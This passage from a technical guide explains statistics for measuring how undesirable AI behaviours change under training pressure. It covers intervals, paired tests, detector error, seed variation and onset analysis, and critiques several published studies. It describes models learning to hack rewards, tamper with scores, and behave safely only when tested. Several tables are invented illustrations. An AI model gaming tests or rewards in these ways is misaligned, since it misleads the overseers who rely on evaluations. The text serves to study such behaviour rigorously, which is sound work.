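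Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, which adjust for small counts, or a Bayesian calculation. If the Bayesian calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then after x flagged outputs out of n, the rate follows a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution. With 9 and 13 flagged pitches, there is about an 80% probability that the trained model's true rate is higher. This is weak evidence of an increase, but readers could mistake it for evidence of no change if it were reported only as "not significant".

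El and Zou's data also happen to show how much the rates vary by chance. They repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. The untrained models don't see the audience, so their rates should have been the same in both versions apart from sampling error. Qwen's base rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one version and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement of 2.3 points is only slightly larger than the 1.9-point gap between its two base rates. For Qwen, averaging the two base rates reduces the increase from 2.9-fold to 2.2-fold, but z is still 3.5.

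A ratio of 2.9 would also be surprising because choosing the better of two outputs can at most double the probability of any output. A model that perfectly imitated the winners could therefore not have more than doubled its disinformation rate. The true ratio may be closer to 2, or fine-tuning may have changed the model in ways that the audience's choices did not directly favour.

El and Zou's standard deviations are much smaller than the errors calculated here because they measure only how much GPT-4o's verdicts changed when it judged the same texts three times. El and Zou divide the average changes by these deviations, which puts the effect on social media disinformation at 22.6 standard deviations from zero. That figure doesn't account for variation between items or between training runs.

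### Comparing the same items

All the models wrote about the same test items, so researchers can pair their scores item by item. Some news articles probably make every model more likely to invent a number, and pairing removes this shared variation from the comparison. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − ρ. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because it requires no extra resources.

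For a yes-or-no detector, only the items on which the verdict changed are informative. If b items were flagged only after training and c only before, then

z ≈ (b − c)/√(b + c).

This is McNemar's test, where b is the number of posts flagged only after text feedback and c is the number flagged only before. Qwen had 17 flagged posts before text feedback and 49 after. The evidence for an increase is strong whether all of the original 17 were flagged again (b = 32, c = 0, z = 5.7) or none were (b = 49, c = 17, z = 3.9).

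Pairing would not make the misrepresentation result statistically significant. With 9 flagged pitches before and 13 after, the most favourable possibility is that four pitches were newly flagged and none stopped being flagged. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so p = 0.125.

Researchers can also reduce noise by sampling several texts per item and averaging the results. Miller calculates that, if items' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per item reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half. Adding more answers can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

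### Correcting for many comparisons

With five detectors, two models and two training methods, the table of rates contains 20 comparisons with an untrained model. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025.

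When the outputs are treated as independent samples, three of the 20 changes pass the uncorrected significance threshold, all of them in social media disinformation. Qwen's increases under rejection fine-tuning (p = 0.0015) and text feedback (p = 0.00006) also pass the corrected threshold, but Llama's decrease under text feedback (p = 0.04) does not. The same two results remain significant under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries.

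Testing each change separately ignores that 18 of the 20 were increases. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would be very rare. But both training methods share the same untrained baseline, and two of the detectors judged the same speeches, so the 20 changes provide much less information than 20 independent ones would.

With the second audience, 13 of the 20 changes were increases. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in every case with both audiences, while results for the other behaviours were mixed. This consistency makes a small general effect on these two behaviours more plausible, even though the individual tests are weak.

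### Detector errors

To estimate the true rate, researchers can reverse the earlier formula for a detector's measured rate, where s is the share of real cases it catches and f the share of other cases it wrongly flags:

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, with an interval that also accounts for the uncertainty in s and f. It shows that an imperfect detector overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.01, for example, the detector overestimates any true rate below 4.8%.

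El and Zou checked each detector against human labels on 10 positive and 10 negative examples. The social media disinformation detector classified 9 of each correctly, which suggests a detection rate of s = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1. Correcting Qwen's measured base rate of 1.66% with these values gives −10%, which is impossible. The detector flagged fewer than 2% of all posts, so its real false-alarm rate must be below about 2%.

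Ten negative examples are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate this low. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500. Lee and colleagues' method divides the labelling effort between positive and negative examples to make the confidence interval as short as possible. For a rare behaviour, most of that effort should go to negative examples.

If s and f are the same for both regimes, detector errors usually shrink a difference but don't reverse it. The errors matter more when training changes how often the detector is wrong. If training made a model's pitches more boastful but no less accurate, and this raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.4%, that alone could increase measured misrepresentation by as much as the increase reported for Qwen.

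Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when language models judged other models' answers to exam questions. One measure of a judge's quality is s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Each regime, like each checkpoint, therefore needs its own labelled examples.

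*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on an LLM judge's raw scores as the current norm and as far too risky.

When few outputs are flagged, people can read them all. Qwen's two sets of posts together contain about 66 flagged posts. Reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each post could remove the false alarms in an afternoon, though they would also need to check a sample of unflagged posts for missed cases.

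### The training run as the unit of analysis

The tests above can show that two trained models differ, but not that the training regime causes the difference, because the same regime with a new seed would also produce a different model. A thousand outputs from one run are a large sample of that run's policy, but they count as only one sample of what the regime produces.

Suppose that the true rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of τ. If researchers train R models and sample n outputs from each, then

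SE² = τ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R·n).

For a regime with an average rate of 5% and a standard deviation between runs (τ) of 2 percentage points, 1,000 outputs from one run give a standard error of 2.1 points, while the same number spread evenly over ten runs gives 0.9 points. Sampling a million outputs from the single run would still leave a standard error of 2 points.

El and Zou appear to have done one training run for each of their 24 combinations of model, task, method and audience. If Qwen's disinformation rate after text feedback varied between seeds with a standard deviation of more than about 1.4 points, even the result with z = 4 would not be statistically significant evidence about the regime. Each run took one or two hours on one processor, so repeating this combination with ten seeds would take 10 to 20 hours of training.

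Some behaviours either take over a run or hardly appear, as reward hacking often does. Researchers can then count runs. Suppose that hacking takes over in 10 of 10 runs under regime A and 6 of 10 under regime B. If the regime made no difference, the four runs without hacking would be a random four of the 20. The probability that all four belong to B is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7)/(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 4.3%.

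Fisher's exact test counts equally extreme results in both directions, which gives p = 0.09. A result of 10 against 5 gives p = 0.03. With three seeds for each regime, even 3 against 0 gives p = 0.10, so no result could reach significance.

Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is conservative for small samples. Their Bayesian method gives a 98% probability that regime A has the higher rate when the result is 10 against 6. A developer choosing between the two regimes could reasonably act on that, but a researcher claiming a general effect would want more runs.

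Reinforcement learning researchers have struggled with this problem for years. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that most studies use 3 to 10 runs, and the most computationally demanding often use fewer than 5. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly sampled small groups of those runs. The median score varied so much between groups that one published ranking was probably reversed. They estimated that comparing medians reliably would take 50 to 100 runs.

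Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals calculated by resampling whole runs, and summarizing performance by the average of the middle half of the scores. That average is a poor choice for undesirable behaviour. If the model learned to hack in 2 of 10 runs, the average would exclude both and show no hacking.

They also warn against comparing one method's best score during training with another's final score. The same warning applies to safety results, because a developer who picks the checkpoint with the least cheating will on average underestimate the regime's true rate of cheating.

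Repeated runs are feasible for small models. In one part of their dataset, Deng and colleagues trained each model with ten independent seeds on 950 programming problems, for up to 400 steps.

### Outputs within prompts within runs

With several runs, outputs are grouped in two ways. Outputs from the same run share that run's quirks, and outputs for the same prompt share its difficulty. A hierarchical model estimates both kinds of variation together with the effect of the regime. For a yes-or-no behaviour, a simple version is

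ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·(regime) + run effect + prompt effect,

where p is the probability that an output shows the behaviour, and the regime variable is 0 for A and 1 for B. The run and prompt effects average zero, and the model estimates how widely each varies. If b = 0.7, moving from A to B roughly doubles the odds of the behaviour.

Such models estimate each group partly from its own data and partly from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the average rate across runs is 5%, with a standard deviation between runs of 2 points, and one run has 3 flagged outputs out of 20. Its raw rate is 15%, but 20 outputs are weak evidence, so the pooled estimate is about 6.4%. If the run had 150 flagged outputs out of 1,000, the raw rate would be the same, but the pooled estimate would be about 14%.

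Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed *HiBayES*, software for fitting hierarchical models, at the UK's AI Security Institute. They designed it partly for expensive tests of AI agents, which may have fewer than 20 results per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) found that methods that ignored how results were grouped gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between AI models. Resampling whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical models gave the most stable results on the agent benchmark.

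In El and Zou's test with human readers, people chose between pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgments, or 56.2%. Treating every judgment as independent gives z = 3.8, but the judgments covered only 49 pairs of pitches, each read by about 19 people. Readers of the same pair probably tended to agree, so this z could be much too high.

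With m judgments per pair and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce z to 2.3, and a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it to 1.8. One could estimate the real correlation from the individual answers. Miller found that this kind of adjustment roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions were about the same passages.

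The right statistical model also depends on the claim being made. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A claim about the wider population needs a wider interval, because another set of questions might have given a different result. The interval for a claim about training regimes must also allow for variation between seeds.

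With one run per regime, a hierarchical model can't separate the effect of the regime from the effect of that run unless the analyst assumes how much results vary between seeds. The simple version above also assumes that run effects follow a normal distribution. If half the runs show no hacking and the other half show it almost all the time, counting the runs of each kind describes the regime better.

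### Rare behaviours

A detector that flags nothing doesn't prove that a behaviour never occurs. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of 1,024 outputs is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a product that writes a million texts a day would produce about 3,000 bad ones. The usual standard error formula gives zero here, which Bowyer and colleagues cite as a clear sign that the formula fails for small counts.

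The same rule applies to training runs. If hacking emerges in none of ten runs, it could still emerge in up to about 26% of future runs. The approximation 3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high because n is small.

Comparing two rare behaviours takes many more outputs than ruling out a common one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, each regime needs about

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_A − p_B)²

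independent outputs. Telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 2% takes about 2,300 per regime. Confirming a change from 0.91% to 1.27% would take about 13,000. With 1,024 pitches, El and Zou had an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.91% only if the new rate was about 2.5% or higher.

When a rare behaviour is much more common with certain prompts, researchers can save effort by testing those prompts more heavily. They then have to reweight the results to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

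### Matching the regimes

Even with perfect measurements, the ranking of two regimes can depend on the point at which researchers compare them. El and Zou trained models with both methods for one pass over the same items. In this comparison, Qwen produced slightly more social media disinformation with text feedback (4.79%) than with rejection fine-tuning (3.97%), but the difference is well within chance (z = 0.9).

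Qwen's posts also won more often after text feedback, beating the untrained model's in 57.5% of comparisons, against 55.4% after rejection fine-tuning. Under both methods, each extra percentage point in the win rate came with about 0.42 extra points of disinformation. If disinformation rises linearly with the win rate, the two methods would therefore produce the same amount of disinformation at the same win rate, and text feedback's higher disinformation rate would reflect only its higher win rate.

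In other cases, the verdict can reverse. The table gives invented results for two regimes.

| Checkpoint | Compute (processor-hours) | Proxy reward | KL from base policy (nats) | Rate of undesirable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A, early | 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 3% |
| Regime A, late | 40 | 2.0 | 5 | 6% |
| Regime B, early | 4 | 1.2 | 5 | 4% |
| Regime B, late | 10 | 2.0 | 8 | 5% |

Regime A looks safer at 10 hours of compute (3% against 5%). Regime B looks safer at a proxy reward of 2.0 (5% against 6%) and at a KL divergence of 5 nats (4% against 6%), but at that divergence it has also gained much less reward than A.

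The best basis for matching two regimes depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A developer with a fixed budget should match on compute, while one who will keep training until the product is good enough should match on quality, preferably measured by the gold reward. When the undesirable behaviour itself earns proxy reward, matching on that reward can hide part of the difference between regimes. If two regimes pass 80% of tests, but one does so by tampering, they may not be equally useful despite their equal scores.

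KL divergence is suitable for studying how behaviour changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. But equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee equal optimization pressure, even between El and Zou's two methods, because learning to predict the audience's thoughts may change a model's weights without making its posts more persuasive.

If researchers save several checkpoints from every run, they can make all three comparisons and test how undesirable behaviour changes across several levels of pressure. They should choose the main basis for comparison before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one favours the regime they prefer.

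### Exploits learned by reinforcement learning and by imitation

Both of El and Zou's methods train a model to imitate preferred texts, so their results are little help in comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) made this comparison using four tasks with deliberate loopholes. A model could exploit them by behaving safely only when it seemed to be under test, copying text to raise an automatic score, changing a score field directly, or overstating how likely its answers were to be correct.

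Models often learned to exploit the loopholes during reinforcement learning, sometimes while their ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved. Student models also learned the exploits through supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of models that already had them. In several cases, an exploit persisted more in models that had learned it by reinforcement learning than in those that had learned it by imitation.

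Comparisons of persistence are especially sensitive to differences in the starting exploit rate. Suppose that corrective training halves the odds of an exploit at every step. A model that starts at 99% would need about seven steps to fall below 50%, while one that starts at 80% would need just over two. The exploit would seem more persistent in the first model, although both models respond to the correction in the same way. A fair comparison therefore requires similar starting exploit rates, the same corrective training, and several runs under each regime.

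*Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa and colleagues, also compares two training methods, but applies them in sequence. On ordinary programming problems, 3% of Qwen3-8B's passing solutions were hacks after fine-tuning on examples, and 17% were hacks after subsequent reinforcement learning on the number puzzle. Because the second stage added more training, the result can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of additional optimization pressure. A better test would continue fine-tuning a second copy of the model on examples until both copies earned the same proxy reward, then compare their hacking rates over several seeds.

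## Testing the shape of the curve: trend, U-shape or threshold

Comparing two levels of optimization pressure can show whether a behaviour became more or less common, but not how it changed in between. In the earlier flattery example, best-of-N returned a flattering answer 50% of the time at N = 1, 14% at N = 5, 33% at N = 16 and 80% at N = 64. An experimenter who tested only N = 1 and N = 16 would conclude that selection reduces flattery, and one who tested only N = 1 and N = 64 would conclude that it increases flattery, but both would miss the U-shape. Two points also can't distinguish a steady trend from a sudden jump.

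To show a trend, researchers need several levels of optimization pressure across which the rate of undesirable behaviour tends to rise or fall. To show a U-shape, they need separate evidence for the fall and the rise. To show a threshold, they need measurements so close together that a gradual curve can't explain the change between them.

### Trends

The Cochran–Armitage test looks for a trend in rates. Give each level i a score xᵢ, such as its KL divergence or simply its rank, and suppose that kᵢ of the nᵢ outputs sampled there show the behaviour. If p̄ is the rate over all levels together, then

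z = Σ xᵢ(kᵢ − nᵢp̄) / √{p̄(1 − p̄)[Σ nᵢxᵢ² − (Σ nᵢxᵢ)²/Σ nᵢ]}.

The top of the fraction is positive when the cases are concentrated at the higher levels.

The test assumes independent observations, and the result can be badly wrong if they aren't. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the only judge of its answers. Such judges accept some worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the researchers put 14 kinds of worthless answer into the model's fine-tuning data, each at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and rotated the doses between seeds. The dose is the model's prior exposure to a bad answer, not how strongly training optimizes it, but the statistics are the same.

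In the main set of 24 runs, a worthless answer took off in 0 of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives z = 2.9 and p = 0.004. However, all nine came from only four kinds of answer, and the researchers had assigned doses to whole groups of answers. So Lyu and colleagues recalculated the trend for all 252,252 ways of dividing the 14 kinds into groups of the same sizes, which gave p = 0.056. With so few kinds, even the most extreme result possible would have given p = 0.017.

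Rank correlation is a simpler test for experiments with one trained model per level. Spearman's ρ is 1 when the rate rises from each level to the next and −1 when it falls each time. If pressure had no effect, every order of the rates would be equally likely. With k levels there are k! possible orders, and two of them rise or fall throughout, so the exact two-sided p-value for either of those two is 2/k!.

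| Levels, one run each | Possible orders | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |

With one run per level, five levels are therefore the minimum for significance at 0.05. Repeating runs can reduce the number of levels needed. Two seeds at each of three levels give 90 distinguishable arrangements of the results, so if every run at a higher level exceeds every run at a lower one, p = 2/90 = 0.022.

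This calculation requires separately trained models. Checkpoints from one run are not interchangeable, because each starts from the one before it. If the rate drifts at random, with rises and falls equally likely, it will rise every time or fall every time across five checkpoints in one run out of eight on average. Researchers can instead calculate one slope for each run and compare the slopes across seeds. Six runs are enough for p = 0.03 if all the slopes have the same sign.

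A test for an upward trend can be significant even if the rate falls over part of the range. With 1,000 outputs at each of N = 1, 2, 5, 16, 64 and 128, the flattery example would give z = 31, although flattery falls by more than two-thirds before it rises.

### A trend from three levels: *Pessimism's Paradox*

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a model kept closer to its starting point while training on a fixed set of preferences (the offline stage) hacks more when it is later optimized against a reward model (the online stage). Developers often train cautiously in the offline stage and expect this to reduce hacking in the online stage.

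They trained a model with 14 billion parameters using DPO, one of the direct preference methods described earlier. They tried three values of β (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Each of the three resulting models then practised on school mathematics problems, with the average score from three small reward models as the proxy reward. The share of correct final answers served as the gold reward. The researchers divided each reward by its value at the start of the online stage and defined

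gap = relative proxy reward − relative gold reward.

Sahoo and colleagues measure damage as the area under the gap over the whole online stage, counting only where the gap is positive. This area rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They report a rank correlation of 1.0 with p < 0.05, and one of their charts shows p as 0.0000. The exact p-value for three points in perfect order is 1/3. The reported zero probably comes from a standard approximation that divides by 1 − ρ², which is zero when the order is perfect.

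The damage figures are also hard to interpret. The gap was negative for most of the online stage, which by the definition above means that accuracy had grown more than the proxy reward, relative to their starting values. The paper describes this as the proxy overestimating performance, but that would make the gap positive. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the model got nothing right in its first evaluation, so later accuracy was divided by almost zero. If so, any later correct answer would have pushed the gap far below zero, where the damage measure does not count it. The low figure of 31.1 could then reflect this division more than the model's behaviour.

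The proposed explanation has little support in the data. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, and that a less varied model finds the reward model's blind spots faster. But entropy was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of β, and it rose slightly during the online stage in the most conservative model. In the paper's proof, which concerns the ideal solution, entropy rises with β, but the proof is meant to support the claim that it falls. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online stage, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

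The paper also fits a curve to the three damage figures and uses it to mark β = 1.08 as the edge of a safe zone. The curve has three adjustable constants, so it passes through any three points that rise in this way. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend at least five to eight values of β, spanning two orders of magnitude, and at least three seeds to estimate the error in the damage figures.

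The study suggests that caution in one stage of training may not carry over to the next, which is worth testing properly. It can't show that conservative training increases hacking, what shape the relationship has, or what causes it.

### U-shapes

Researchers usually test for a U-shape by fitting a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and checking whether c differs significantly from zero. Simonsohn (2017) shows in *Two-lines* that, in some realistic conditions, this test finds a U-shape every time in data that follow y = log(x), a curve that never changes direction.

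Suppose that a model's hacking rate is 0%, 50%, 70%, 78%, 80%, 80% and 80% at seven evenly spaced checkpoints. The rate rises and levels off, but the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 87% just after the fifth checkpoint and drops to 74% by the seventh, and its c is significant (p = 0.01). A quadratic can't stay level, so one that follows the steep early rise and the flattening after it has to bend downwards later.

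In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found this error in a published study that claimed people are most creative when they use AI moderately. About 38% of the participants were at the low end of the scale, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% were at the high end, where it supposedly fell. When he removed the participants at the low end, the downturn at the high end disappeared. The same error can occur with training curves if researchers save many checkpoints early in a run and few later on.

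Simonsohn instead proposes fitting two straight lines, one to the low levels of pressure and one to the high levels. The data support a U-shape only if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. The creativity study failed this test (p = 0.81). In the hacking example, the second line would be flat.

The lines must not be forced to meet, because each must estimate the average slope in its own range. The test also needs standard errors that allow the noise to differ between levels. Without them, it produced false U-shapes about 20% of the time on one set of simulated data. This matters for behaviour rates, since a rate near 50% is much noisier than one near 0%.

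Choosing where to divide the data is the hardest part. Simonsohn uses a procedure he calls Robin Hood, which moves the division to give the weaker line more data and the stronger line less. Dividing at the lowest or highest point of a fitted quadratic turned out to be a poor choice. Each line needs at least two levels of pressure, so the test needs at least four, and six or more would be much safer.

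A shallower dip takes more outputs to detect. Under the training formula, flattery fell from 50% to 44% before it rose. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that fall with 80% probability takes about 1,100 independent outputs at each of the two levels. In the best-of-N version, flattery fell to 14%, and about 25 outputs per level would usually be enough to detect the fall.

### Thresholds

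A threshold model has a breakpoint c, with one rate below it and another above it. The natural rival is a logistic curve with midpoint c and steepness s:

rate = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−s(x − c))).

As s grows, the logistic curve approaches a jump, so the logistic model can always fit a given set of data at least as well as the breakpoint model. Comparing their fit to those data therefore can't show which model is right. Researchers should instead fit both models to some of the runs and compare how well they predict the others, because an unnecessary slope parameter doesn't automatically improve those predictions.

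The comparison also needs data from inside the supposed jump. Suppose hacking follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at step 250 and s = 0.1. The rate is then 0.7% at step 200 and 99.3% at step 300. If these are the only two checkpoints, a model with a breakpoint anywhere between them fits just as well. At step 240, the logistic curve predicts 27%, while the breakpoint model predicts either 0.7% or 99.3%, depending on where its breakpoint lies. If 27 of 100 new outputs at that step show hacking, the data clearly contradict the breakpoint model.

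Ordinary significance tables don't apply to a breakpoint found by searching the data, because checking many possible breakpoints makes it more likely that one will show a convincing jump by chance. Researchers can get a more accurate p-value by simulating data from the fitted logistic curve and repeating the whole search on each simulated dataset.

At some thresholds, the curve changes slope without jumping. In the earlier example, the agent with a limited effort budget put no effort into weakening its scorer until the budget passed 4 units, then gradually more as the budget grew. A model with two flat levels would describe this curve badly. A better test compares a smooth curve with a flat line joined to a rising one at the threshold.

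### How measurement creates or hides thresholds

All-or-nothing measures can create a threshold, as in the earlier example of a hack that requires ten correct actions. The main evidence comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which examined abilities that other researchers had labelled as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two measures, both of which gave full marks or none.

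Small test sets can also make a gradual increase look like a threshold. Suppose the true rate of a behaviour triples at each level of pressure: 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.9%, 2.7%, 8.1% and 24.3%. With 100 outputs per level, the first two levels would both show no cases about two-thirds of the time, and the behaviour would seem to begin at the third. When Schaeffer and colleagues enlarged their arithmetic tests, they found that models that had seemed unable to do the tasks occasionally succeeded.

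*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* raises two objections to the conclusions of Schaeffer and colleagues. The first is that a smoother measure can miss what matters. For example, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong, but its answer is 7,000 below the correct sum of 9724. The second is that their threshold for a jump is too high. They divide the range of a model family's results by the typical difference in results between models of neighbouring sizes, and the score has to exceed 100. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5.

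Averaging over runs can hide a jump. In this invented example, five runs of one regime each switch from no hacking to constant hacking at a different step.

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 150 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
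| 250 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average hacking rate across runs rises 20 points every 50 steps, although no single run hacks at an intermediate rate. A developer who saw only the average might expect plenty of warning before a run hacks at a high rate.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the split between seeds mentioned earlier. They trained hundreds of small models at each size to add numbers, changing only the seed, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs grew more gradually. The split between successful and failed runs remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not caused it.

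Zhao and colleagues also found that average accuracy on a counting task sometimes fell as models grew, even though the average among successful runs kept improving. The dip came from a change in the share of runs that succeeded. If misbehaviour works the same way, the average could follow a U-shape even if no single run did.

Psychologists have run into the same problem in studies of memory. *Revisiting Hebb* reanalysed experiments in which people saw the same list many times. Average recall improved gradually with each repetition, but individuals' recall began improving later and then rose more steeply, and some people never learned the list.

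One remedy is to align runs by onset before averaging, so that the horizontal axis shows steps before and after each run's onset. This can create a false jump, because a noisy rate is likely to be unusually high when it first crosses the cutoff used to define onset. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the outputs at each checkpoint to locate the onset and the other half to draw the curve.

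Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden. With the growth rate of 0.05 used earlier, the measured rate could be 8% at one checkpoint and 92% at the next, 100 steps later. Wide spacing can also hide a change of direction. In Wu and Tang's runs, where tampering declined between about steps 10 and 25 and then returned, checkpoints at steps 5 and 50 would both have shown tampering.

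### Onset as time-to-event data

If a behaviour appears abruptly in each run, the step at which it appears is more informative than the average rate. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses, also suits the time until a run begins to hack.

Their main advantage is in handling runs that end without an onset. Such a run is *censored*, meaning that any onset would have come after the last recorded step. For these runs, Deng and colleagues recorded the last step as the onset, which makes the mean too low. It also makes the median too low when most runs are censored, but doesn't affect the median when more than half of the runs reach onset.

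The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs that have not reached onset by step t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every onset step up to t,

where d is the number of runs that reach onset at that step, and n is the number still under observation without an onset just before it.

Suppose a regime has ten runs of up to 400 steps. Five reach onset, at steps 100, 140, 180, 260 and 300. One crashes at step 200, and four finish without hacking. After the first three onsets, S is 70%. The crash leaves six runs under observation, so the onset at step 260 multiplies S by 5/6, to 58%, and the one at step 300 multiplies it by 4/5, to 47%. The median onset is step 300, where S first drops below 50%. An analyst who left out the five runs without an onset would get a median of 180 and think the regime is much more dangerous than it is.

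The area under this curve, called the restricted mean, is the average number of steps without hacking within the 400-step limit, here 294. It is useful when too few runs reach onset to give a median. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses it, along with Kaplan–Meier curves, to measure how long simulated agents wait before eating a marshmallow. If no run reaches onset, the restricted mean equals the length of the experiment. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) notes that a ratio to such a figure compares a regime with the time limit, not with a real onset.

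Researchers can compare regimes by their median onsets or with the log-rank test, which compares the whole curves. Either way, the sample size is the number of runs. With only three runs, resampling them to get an interval doesn't help much, because there are only ten different resamples.

Lyu and colleagues show how this works for reward hacking. They sampled 200 answers from the model every 10 steps. They recorded an onset when the share of one kind of worthless answer was at least 5 percentage points above its level at the start of training for two evaluations in a row. Requiring a second evaluation helps guard against false alarms, since checking 14 kinds of answer at 30 evaluations gives each run 420 chances of one. Once one kind took over a run, the others had little chance to spread, so the researchers treated them as censored from that point.

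They predicted onset from "exposure", the number of worthless answers of one kind that the judge would reward at each step if the model did not change. A 2.7-fold increase in exposure multiplied the chance of onset at any step by about 10, though with a wide interval (5 to 59). Across the main runs, the time to onset was roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure.

The researchers then recorded forecasts before training ten new runs. For one run with an exposure of 3.3, they predicted onset at step 82 (90% window 44 to 153), and it came at step 60. They predicted the right kind of answer in nine of the ten runs, and all nine onsets fell inside their windows. This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, but the forecasts were late for all six runs in which the researchers had put only two kinds of worthless answer into the data. Those runs reached onset at 62–73% of the forecast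 time. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers already knew which loopholes to look for.

### Designing an experiment

A reasonable experiment on a single training regime would use ten seeds and 400 steps, sampling 200 outputs from each run every 20 steps, including step 0. This comes to 42,000 outputs, about 4% of the million or so that the ten runs would generate during training at 256 outputs per step. If the experimenters also save the weights every 5 steps, they can later sample more closely around each run's onset. They can then fit the breakpoint and logistic models on five runs and test them on the other five.

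When pressure depends on a setting such as β, each level needs its own training runs. Six levels with three seeds each would take 18 runs. The levels should be spaced by a roughly constant ratio, for example 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, to cover a wide range without leaving a large gap at the low end. Best-of-N takes much less compute to study, because a single pool of 1,024 outputs per prompt can supply every N from 1 to 1,024. However, the results at different N share outputs, so resampling needs to be done by prompt, keeping each prompt's results at every N together.

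Before training, the experimenters should write down the measure of pressure, the prompts, the detector, the denominator, the definition of onset, the length of the runs and how they will treat runs that crash. They should also choose one shape as the main hypothesis and specify its test, including the rule for placing a breakpoint. Otherwise they could try a trend, a U-shape and a threshold in turn and report whichever came out significant. Predicting the step at which onset will occur, within a stated window, makes the test stricter.

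The main chart should show every run as a thin line, with the average drawn over them, to show whether a gentle slope in the average hides sharp jumps in individual runs. In a second version with log-odds on the vertical axis, steady logistic growth appears as a straight line, which helps to distinguish it from a real change of pace. Plotting the proxy and gold rewards on the same horizontal axis shows whether the behaviour changed when the two diverged. The Kaplan–Meier curve should appear beside these charts, with the number of runs still under observation printed below it, because its right-hand end may be based on only two or three runs.

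## Where controls should be concentrated

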